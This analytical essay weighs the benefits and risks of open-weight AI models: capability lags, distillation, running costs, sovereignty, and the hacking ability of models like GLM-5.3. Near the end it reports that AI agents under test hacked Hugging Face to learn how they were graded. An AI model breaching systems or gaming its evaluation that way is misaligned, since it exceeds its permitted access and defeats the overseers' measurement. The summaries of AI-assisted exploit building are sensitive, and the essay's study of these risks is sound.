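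The research group Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This method favors open models, because one can count as having caught up while its score is still slightly lower. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the gap grew to six months.

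The gap may be longer than six months, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. So the gap in general ability stayed the same or widened slightly, while AISI saw the gap in hacking narrow.

The most recent general measurement is from December 3, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the earlier release of the first public closed model that scored as high on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. It was still the best open model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so a figure taken just after a big release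 will look short. The table compares the 2026 measurements and includes a few later ones from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Who measured it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Tests that DeepSeek selected | DeepSeek | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five fields, some tests private | CAISI | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 5 months |
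| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | AISI | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | CAISI | About 6 months |
| Best open model each day, January to May | General ability | Epoch AI | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Best open models, September | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
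| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | Raschka | 64 days at release |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | General ability | Raschka | 175 days at release |

These lags are a reasonable estimate of L for a frontier company deciding whether to publish its weights, but not for a company further back. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the public would have had to wait for the next open model of the same quality, no matter how long ago a closed model had reached that level. No such open model had appeared by December 3, so L was at least 29 days and could be much longer.

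### Distillation

The lag is short partly because of distillation. A competitor writes a large number of questions, sends them to a closed model and saves the answers. It then trains its own model on them, adjusting the weights to make each saved answer more likely. This is easier than finding a way to produce good answers from scratch, because the original developer has already done that expensive search.

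At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost only $10,000. But the competitor still needs a capable model to start with, chips to train it on and engineers who know what to ask. It also learns only from the closed model's answers, so if the provider blocks questions about a subject, the competitor gets no examples on that subject.

Distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much better at websites than at hacking, as the headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. If Moonshot copied Fable 5's answers, as the White House alleges, the restrictions on Fable 5 would have kept most working attacks out of the training data. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into web design.

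A developer can make distillation harder by limiting who can query the model, but this may not delay competitors much. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, and an open model still matched it on AISI's new networks about five months later. But Fable 5, which has similar technical foundations, was publicly available for most of that period.

### Leaks and theft

A leak can reduce the lag to almost nothing. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly for download. Meta had chosen the recipients carefully, but a single careless or uncooperative recipient could make the weights public.

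The weights of even a very large model can fit on a portable hard drive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes. A thief who copied a closed model of that size wouldn't have to do the research or pay for the training, and could get a model its developer hadn't released yet.

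However, theft does not necessarily make a model public. A government that steals weights will probably want to keep them from its own rivals, so the theft adds one well-resourced holder without giving anyone else access. The lags in the table would not reveal such a theft, because testers can only compare models they know about. Cottier recommended that leading developers spend more on securing their research, but had not worked out what this would cost.

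### Falling costs help leaders too

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper as chips and methods improve. Meta's final training run for OPT-175B cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's had two years earlier. This limits how long an owner can keep a capability scarce by guarding the weights, because more and more people can afford to train a model that has it.

More efficient training spreads existing AI capabilities to more developers, but they don't necessarily catch up with the richest ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and then training becomes ten times as efficient. A company with $10 million can now afford to train that model, which is the access effect. A company with $100 million can now train a model that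 would previously have cost $1 billion, which is the performance effect.

This may help explain why Epoch AI's estimates of the lag have stayed at three to four months since 2023, even though training has become cheaper. It also means the biggest spenders will usually reach a new dangerous ability first, and will have some time before smaller developers can reproduce it.

### Who can run a free download

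Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people can run it. A model's weights normally have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. An Nvidia H200, one of the data-centre chips that CAISI rented to test GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, while an ordinary laptop has perhaps 16. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill twenty H200s. Compressing them to half that size, which can make the answers less accurate, would still require ten.

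Setting up a large language model also takes skill. In 2022, Cottier estimated that running BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, for 24 hours on rented hardware would cost $240 and produce 150 million words. The same amount of text from OpenAI's service would have cost $4,000. But running BLOOM would have required an outstanding computer-science graduate, or someone equally able, and three months of preparation. Cottier estimated that producing as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year would cost $160,000 for computing and $250,000 for staff.

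Costs like these are small for a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group, but too high for most individuals. So most people who use a very large open model run it through a hosting company. They may pay less than they would for a closed model, because any company can host the same weights and compete on price. But they don't get the privacy of a local copy, and the host can monitor them and close their accounts, as the provider of a closed model can.

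In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from up to a year earlier. Someone with a single gaming computer may therefore wait up to a year for a private copy of the latest abilities, even when a large company can download an equivalent after four months. The longer wait applies both to a village clinic with no internet connection and to a fraudster who wants to avoid a host's monitoring.

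## What people gain from downloadable models

People can run a downloadable model privately, adapt it, study its inner workings and keep it for as long as they like. They also usually pay less for it than for a closed model. But closed services offer some of the same benefits. A clinic that would do just as well using a closed model through a website gains nothing from having the weights. So b, the monthly benefit of sharing, should include only the benefits people get beyond what closed services offer.

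### Lower prices

Any company with enough chips can sell access to an open model without having to recover the cost of training it, while only the developer and its partners can sell access to a closed one. Competition among the sellers of an open model pushes its price down towards the cost of running it.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared open and closed models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Sixteen companies sold access to the open model DeepSeek-V3 there, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold access to GPT-5. In the summer of 2025, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Closed models still had about 80% of the usage and 96% of the revenue.

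Nagle and Yue then estimated how much customers could have saved. For each closed model and each week from June to August, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a standard test and cost less. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00. Whenever they found such a model, they calculated the savings from moving all of the closed model's usage to it. They repeated this with four tests and three rules for choosing among the suitable open models. The estimated savings ranged from 57% to 80% of spending on OpenRouter, with a median of 71%.

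OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, so Nagle and Yue scaled the result up. They estimated the whole market at $35.1 billion in 2025, based on a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies, which gives savings of $24.8 billion a year. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

This is an estimate of what customers could have saved, and it assumes they care only about price and test scores. Tests can miss qualities such as reliability, and a company that has tuned its software to one model has to redo that work for another. Customers with good reasons to keep their current model were losing less than the estimate suggests. Others were mistaken, such as organisations that told Nagle and Yue that using an open model would expose their data to competitors.

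A lower bill isn't necessarily a gain for society either. Suppose GPT-4.1 and Qwen 235B each cost $0.15 per million tokens to run. A customer who switches from GPT-4.1 at $2.00 to Qwen at $0.18 saves $1.82. The company hosting Qwen earns $0.03, and OpenAI loses $1.85 that it might have spent on training its next model, so the gains and losses cancel out. Society gains when someone who wouldn't have paid $2.00 starts using a model at $0.18, but the estimate leaves out these new uses.

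Nagle and Yue also did the reverse calculation, which is closer to what b should measure. They estimated how much more users of open models would have paid if those models had disappeared and everyone had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. The increase was only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, partly because some closed models are cheap too. This estimate is probably too low, because it excludes models that people run themselves, fine-tuned models and any downward pressure that open models put on the prices of closed ones.

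The use of open-weight models has also grown since then. In June 2026, they accounted for 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that the investor Tunguz could classify as open or closed. If the benefit had grown in proportion, it would be about $1.2 billion to $4.1 billion in a market the size of 2025's. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch models, so usage has probably changed less in the rest of the market.

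### Private and offline use

Whatever a user types into a closed model goes to the provider's computers. In 2025, Germany's data protection authority ruled that DeepSeek's app was breaking the law by sending users' data to China, and wanted Apple and Google to take it down. Italy's regulator barred the company from handling Italians' data. But the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that these measures concern the hosted app, and that an open model running on the user's own hardware doesn't send data anywhere.

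A closed provider can promise to delete a customer's data or keep it in a particular country. That is enough for many businesses, but some customers can't or won't trust the provider. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who used a model in therapy and needed to run it locally to protect patients' privacy. Hosted services also need an internet connection, so the whole benefit of offline use comes from having the weights.

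Lee and colleagues studied why people run models themselves. They analysed 134 discussions from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for such users, chosen from more than 52,000 posts between March 2023 and January 2025. Members valued privacy and reliability. One complained that unannounced updates to a closed service had broken their work; a local copy changes only if its owner changes it. Others wanted models that wouldn't refuse to write horror stories or erotic role-play. These users benefit from the removal of safeguards, but the same removal makes open weights dangerous when other people use them.

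Members disagreed about cost. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models. Both could be right, because the first left out the price of the machine. At a saving of $380 per 8-billion-token batch, a $3,800 computer would pay for itself after ten batches, which is plausible for someone who processes text in bulk but not for someone who asks a few questions a day.

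The forum's members are enthusiasts, and the researchers picked relevant threads with many comments, so the study can show what reasons people have but not how common each reason is. Even these enthusiasts complained about difficult installation and weaker performance. Most people would probably find both more off-putting.

### Languages and specialised work

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, while adapting a finished one costs far less. A team that speaks a minority language can collect texts in that language and fine-tune an open model, even if no large company sees a market for it. Bengio and colleagues also mention legal drafting and medical note-taking, but don't estimate how many people gain from any of these uses.

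Several closed providers, including OpenAI, let customers fine-tune their models, but the provider decides which models and methods are available and keeps the tuned version on its own servers. Someone who fine-tunes an open model can publish the result for others to improve. One r/LocalLLaMA member released a small tuned model, WizardVicunaLM, but couldn't afford to train larger versions. Other members donated the computing power and shared three sizes of the model with the forum.

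The language benefit of open models is uncertain. Lee and colleagues found that some members kept using closed models because they handled diverse languages better. An open model may therefore help most with languages that closed models also handle badly, provided someone has the texts and skill to adapt it. Most users would gain little from a tuned open model if a closed one already handles their language well.

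### Research that needs the weights

A researcher who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer can record the numbers that pass between its layers, then change some of them and see whether the answer changes. An ordinary online service returns only the answer, so Tse and colleagues count this kind of research among the benefits of open weights. They add that outsiders can check a developer's claims about a model and attack it with the same tools a criminal would use.

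A closed developer could let researchers it chooses do all this on its own premises. They would also get access to its strongest model, which matters if findings from a weaker open model don't carry over to it. But the developer might turn away the researchers most likely to embarrass it, whereas anyone can study an open model without asking permission.

When more researchers examine a model, someone is more likely to find a flaw, though Bengio and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed. The provider of a closed model can then fix the flaw for every user at once, but people who have downloaded an open model may never install the corrected version.

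### The June 2026 suspension

Users who have a copy of the weights can also keep running a model if its provider withdraws the service. The US order of June 12, 2026 led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, in the US and abroad, for nearly three weeks. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) says the government acted because of the models' hacking capabilities.

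The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware anywhere. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats all three as responses to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but Z.ai must have started training GLM-5.2 before the order.

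A copy of GLM-5.2 would have been a partial substitute at best, since in tests it matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. Suppose losing Fable 5 cost a company $50,000 a day and a local model could have prevented 70% of the loss. That would have saved $665,000 over nineteen days. If the chance of such a suspension is 5% a year, keeping the local model ready is worth about $33,000 a year. That might not cover hardware and staff for an ordinary company, but a hospital or an army that must keep operating would value a local model much more.

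The order covered only two models, so customers could also have switched to another closed model. Having a second provider protects customers well if one company goes bankrupt or changes its terms. But if both providers are American, it doesn't protect a foreign customer from a broader order by the US government.

### Countries that rely on foreign models

Governments were already worrying about this before June. The Sovereign AI Index, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists 139 government-backed projects to build national AI capability in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. The projects cover computing, models and data. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's compilers, lists Meta's Llama, Qwen and the French company Mistral's models among those that such projects build on, though some countries train their own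 models from scratch.

In April, CNAS (2026) wrote that countries increasingly saw open weights as the most practical way to avoid depending on a single supplier. It advised Washington to respond that sovereignty depends on service that continues in a crisis, and that American companies were well placed to provide it. The suspension two months later made that argument much harder to make. While it was in effect, Saif Khan predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would, at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models to the best American ones.

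But China can restrict its models too. In July, its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by banning public release, according to CNAS. By August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) predicted a three-level system. Companies could release basic models freely, the government would review the security of frontier models, and the most sensitive ones would stay in China.

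On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad but exempts access through a programming interface. CNAS introduced its analysis, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by calling the draft a sign of a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. However, on October 22, a state-affiliated account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the release of open models but isn't doing so now.

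The American order cut off a service, whereas the Chinese draft would leave Chinese companies' services running and restrict downloadable copies of their models. A hospital abroad could then keep using DeepSeek's website, which sends its data to China, but might not be allowed to run the next model on its own machines. It would still get the low price, but would lose the privacy and security of supply that come with running its own copy.

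Neither government can delete copies that people already have, but those copies go out of date. If closed models keep improving and no successor is released, a model that is two months behind the best closed one at release will be fourteen months behind a year later. Open weights therefore protect a country from losing the models it already has, but do much less to keep it from falling behind.

The supply also depends on companies continuing to give away expensive models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) fits an economic model to data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and estimates that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to a developer. Developers must be counting on later gains, and may stop publishing if they no longer expect them.

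A second article in Lawfare compares China's open models to the subsidised telecoms equipment it sold to poorer countries twenty years ago. Ethiopia became dependent on one Chinese supplier, and took years to regain some bargaining power with the help of another. On this view, a supplier attracts customers with a free model, and they then need the chips and software around it. The comparison seems right about chips, but too pessimistic about models. A government can replace a model much more easily than a phone network, although it would have to repeat any fine-tuning. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a bigger step, in which middle powers would combine open models with hardware from various suppliers. This would work only if they agreed on standards and pooled their purchasing power.

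### Weights alone, or data and code as well

Most of these benefits need only the weights, but some require the developer to publish more, and others are available with less. The levels below follow a scale from Bengio and colleagues.

| What the developer offers | What outsiders can do that the previous level did not allow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A website or app | Use the model in the ways the app permits | Midjourney v7 |
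| A programming interface | Build their own software on the model | Claude 4 |
| Fine-tuning through the interface | Adapt the model by the provider's methods | GPT-5 |
| Weights | Run the model offline, change it freely, study its insides, keep it | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Examine the training data, retrain the model | BLOOM |
| The same without limits on use | Reuse everything for any purpose | OLMo |

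Sharing a model's training data helps people understand why the model behaves as it does. Researchers can check, for example, whether the questions in a test were already in the data, in which case a high score means little. If the training code is shared too, they can remove part of the data, retrain the model and see what changes.

Few people can afford to retrain a large model, so most benefit from published training data only through what researchers learn from it. On r/LocalLLaMA, some members insisted that a model isn't open source without its data and code. Others were happy with any release they could use, and one called the source of a language model "economically useless" compared with the weights. The two groups wanted different things from a model, and the second was largely right about what people need to run or adapt one. Publishing the data also adds a risk if the data itself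 is dangerous, as measurements of how viruses infect people might be.

### When the benefits are likely to outweigh the risk

Bengio and colleagues conclude that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Tse and colleagues cite this conclusion in support of their framework for the most capable open models, but leave out the condition about dangerous capabilities. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, publishes some of the most capable open models. Tse and colleagues do add that the benefits don't settle whether a developer should release any particular model.

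The omitted condition matters because many of the benefits don't require a very capable model. The program that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves fits on a phone, and a fairly small model can take medical notes without sending them to anyone. Developers can publish small models at little added risk and still provide much of the privacy, offline use and adaptation described here.

The case for publishing the strongest models has to depend on benefits that small models can't provide. Strong open models put pressure on the prices of the best closed ones, give researchers something closer to the frontier to study, and let demanding work continue when a provider withdraws. Defenders against cyberattacks may want to run them on their own machines, and some people value them as a check on concentrated power. But Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well in AISI's hacking tests as Mythos 5, which the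 US government had considered dangerous enough to restrict. The conclusion of Bengio and colleagues doesn't justify releasing a model like that.

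## Open weights and cyberattacks

In late August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find flaws in software. The release is the best test so far of whether spreading a dangerous ability does harm. GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, but anyone could download it, whereas Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to chosen defenders in April. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned on August 17 about open models with hacking skills at or near the leading level. Z.ai delayed the weights by two weeks for safety work. It argued that an open world "must also have an open shield", according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

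Many groups can run GLM-5.3 privately, because its 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3 has, fit on three H200 chips at one byte each. However, L, the delay that withholding it would have caused attackers, was only about ten weeks, because Moonshot published the weights of a similar model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4.

### What GLM-5.3 could do

Z.ai published the first scores. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, higher than the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into exploits (working attacks), it scored lower than both. Z.ai had a product to promote and chose which results to publish.

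Anthropic's researchers then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse were also weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, and that defenders could benefit too.

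Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits from a finding that a free competitor is dangerous. But it also had to admit that the free model nearly equalled the one it had thought too risky to release, which is poor advertising for its own products. Testers without a competing product also found the model unusually capable. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment of September 17, which Fasano and colleagues quote. The American government does, however, want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

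GLM-5.3 was less impressive at whole operations, where an attacker has to get through many stages in a row. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular set it 13 simulated attacks of this kind, and the model completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but counting an attack as completed after a single success is a generous standard. Irregular works in AI security, so it gains when companies worry about attacks by AI.

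### Fixes that reveal flaws

A software fix protects people only once they have installed it. Mozilla publishes changes to its Firefox browser's code before it sends them to users in an update, so an attacker can read a fix and work out the flaw it corrects. The time between publishing a fix and delivering it is called the patch gap. This gap used to matter less because turning a fix into an attack took considerable time and skill.

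*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this alone. The experiment imitated an unsophisticated hacker. For each Firefox version, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information available on the day of release. It had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and attacking each version cost about $1,000 in compute.

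At that price, keeping up with weekly releases would cost about $52,000 a year, which a criminal group could afford. But to get to that point, Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on its Firefox research, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, whose October 27 fix should make later attacks harder.

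The model failed against Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about as much on that attempt. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since another attempt with better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Epoch AI sells no competing model, and its researchers explicitly make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. Their experiment shows that a cheap attack was possible during GLM-5.3's ten weeks, but not that any criminal carried one out.

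### What happened in October 2026

So many serious flaws and break-ins came to light in the second half of October that people began to call the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a software developer's account of a single week, lists eight sets of problems. The most prominent was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on their servers. According to *PHP2Shell* (The Hacker News, 2026), the flaws were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and PHP's developers had to schedule emergency fixes because someone had leaked the details.

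GitLab, which programmers use to store and manage code, had a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw could let an outsider run programs on a GitLab server without logging in, and it affected 12 years of releases, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). The other cases in the table come mainly from Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a newsletter, so their details are less certain.

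| Target | What went wrong | Damage reported |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | Two flaws let outsiders run code on servers | Attackers reached password hashes and login secrets at a European government body |
| GitLab | Two flaws of maximum severity | Alpine Linux rebuilt its server after an attack through one of them |
| LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models | Someone published a version containing a password stealer | Number of victims unclear |
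| Zeabur, a hosting company | Break-in | 321,810 compromised accounts; the company is closing |
| eMudhra, which vouches for websites' identities | Trivially simple keys, one of them the number 4 | The company is leaving that business |
| ConnectWise, a software company | Break-in that Microsoft attributes to a China-aligned group | Privileged access to some Microsoft 365 customers' systems, in some cases within three hours |

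A newly disclosed flaw does no damage by itself, and its disclosure makes people safer if a friendly researcher finds it and everyone installs the fix. The best-documented harm was the PHP2Shell breach of a European government body, described in The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). Sources disagree about whether one of the most widely reported attacks succeeded. Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, writes that hackers exploited a flaw at Alpine Linux, which makes a small operating system, while The Hacker News calls the same event an attempt.

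AI played some part in several of these cases, but public reports have not established that GLM-5.3 or any other open-weight model caused the damage. The government breach showed signs of agentic AI, a model that carries out a series of steps on its own, but The Hacker News does not identify the model. Le Fil IA reports that the group behind the ConnectWise attack used ARTEX, an open framework that gives a model tools and instructions for break-ins, but an open framework doesn't necessarily run on an open model. A researcher claimed to have broken eMudhra's keys with a single request to Claude, a closed model.

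Some of the October incidents had more ordinary causes. According to Silcock, someone leaked the PHP flaws before the fixes were ready, and someone else accidentally posted Linux flaws in the wrong group chat. Blaming every incident on open models would greatly overstate h, the monthly harm from extra misuse.

The missing evidence doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is harmless either. No provider keeps records of a model that runs on a criminal's own machines, so investigators would struggle to identify GLM-5.3 even if attackers used it often. A large rise in damage would be easier to see, but it would be hard to tell how much of it was due to GLM-5.3 rather than to closed models or better reporting.

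### Lambert's prediction

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that GLM-5.3 was proving much less dangerous than people had feared. By his account, the model had reached the level that made Mythos Preview alarming, yet little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. Blanco, citing Lambert, found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model by October 6. Lambert also thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought there would have been more incidents, but only because existing trends would have sped up.

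The argument was useful because people had made predictions that events could contradict. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview reached criminals or hostile states. Anthropic warned more cautiously that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". A quiet September counts against Wiblin's prediction more than against Anthropic's.

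But the uneventful September is weaker evidence about an April release than Lambert suggested. Defenders had almost five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. During the limited release, called Project Glasswing, they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September therefore faced software that defenders had already searched with a similar model, which would not have been the case in April. September may have been uneventful because defenders had this head start.

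In the October 30 post, written after Black October, Lambert still largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Software companies now had to make an expensive change in how they worked. Lambert also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability, though so far the chaos had mostly affected people who run large digital products.

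One possible exception was the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. TechCrunch reported on October 29 that it had paused withdrawals when hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert mentions the case but notes that cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed. The case would be a poor measure of what AI has added.

The revised view fits the evidence better than the original view or Wiblin's prediction. GLM-5.3 did not bring down public infrastructure within two months, so the most dramatic forecasts were wrong at least about timing. It could still have made many smaller attacks easier. Two months is also a short test, because companies may discover a break-in long after it happens.

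### What attackers and defenders gain

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, has argued both sides. His *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes how privately run models could help criminals with a whole operation. An attacker could supervise a team of AI agents as they break into a network, keep their access and spread to other machines. Saxe argues that no single task holds most criminal groups back, so a model that helps with many tasks could change their work more than one that excels at finding flaws. With an open model, criminals could do all this without a provider watching.

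Saxe (2026) opposes restrictions on both open and closed models, arguing in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that defenders stand to gain more from AI than attackers. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have many more chips, and control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation with older methods, so they have less room to improve. Saxe adds that AI had been good at writing deceptive messages for several years without transforming crime.

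If elite groups gain little, the main beneficiaries are the less skilled people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who can use an exploit but couldn't have made one. Epoch AI's experiment imitated such a person. So there could be many more competent attackers, even if the best ones were no more dangerous.

Having many defenders helps, but it doesn't protect everyone equally. If defenders found 99% of serious flaws before attackers did, attackers would still find ten out of every 1,000 first, and each of those might affect thousands of organisations. Small projects may also have nobody with time to search their code. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects with one of its models, and says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Baptista and Chen report that the company argued for giving advanced defensive tools to smaller security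 teams, not only to the partners of a few closed developers.

Hugging Face used an open model for defence after a cyberattack in July 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face to learn how they were being graded. Hugging Face wanted to investigate the break-in with AI, but the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios.

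The closed services had failed to provide this benefit. Investigators have to examine attack code, and a filter may not be able to tell them from attackers. A provider could solve this by approving investigators in advance, but a company without approval can't wait for it in the middle of a break-in. The case also shows that closed models can cause serious incidents themselves. But it doesn't show that Z.ai should have released GLM-5.3, because Hugging Face managed with the weaker GLM-5.2.

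In 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan were among the researchers who rated the added hacking risk of open models as low, assuming that better models would not dramatically change the balance. By September 2026 they thought it plausible, but not certain, that more capable agents would upset that balance, and they admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Their earlier verdict was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it is no longer a good reason to dismiss the risk from models like GLM-5.3.

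Saxe's last argument is about dependence on China. If American companies stop publishing strong models, much of the world may run Chinese ones on important servers, and Saxe considers this a greater danger than giving attackers better American models. Even if Saxe is right, this argument is about which country's open models people use, and it doesn't make the models less useful to attackers. Saxe also gives no estimate for comparing the two dangers.

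### Why patching speed matters

The balance may depend more on how soon fixes reach users than on who finds more flaws. Once a fix is public, attackers need time to turn it into an exploit, and users are exposed from when the exploit is ready until they install the update. The table shows how many days users are exposed. The 20-day figure is invented, while the shorter times are Epoch AI's time limit for each attempt and GLM-5.3's fastest success.

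| Time attackers need | Update arrives after 30 days | After 7 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 10 days | None | None |
| 2 days | 28 days | 5 days | None |
| 12 hours | 29.5 days | 6.5 days | 12 hours |

If defenders deliver updates weekly, an attacker who needs 20 days to prepare is too late, but one who needs two days has five days to attack. Cutting the preparation time to 12 hours adds only another day and a half. Defenders would gain much more by delivering updates daily. So a model like GLM-5.3 makes slow updates far more dangerous, and the remaining harm depends mostly on how quickly defenders deliver them.

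Finding flaws faster can temporarily increase the risk of attack. Attackers who can read the changes can use each fix to locate the flaw it repairs, so a successful search by defenders gives them thousands of leads. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they can deliver them, and shorten the time that fixes spend in test versions. They also advise against fixing several flaws at once if attackers could combine them. Secrecy is awkward for open-source projects, which normally make code changes public as they happen. It may not protect closed software for long, since AI can examine the finished program to work out what was fixed, as Mythos Preview has done on Windows.

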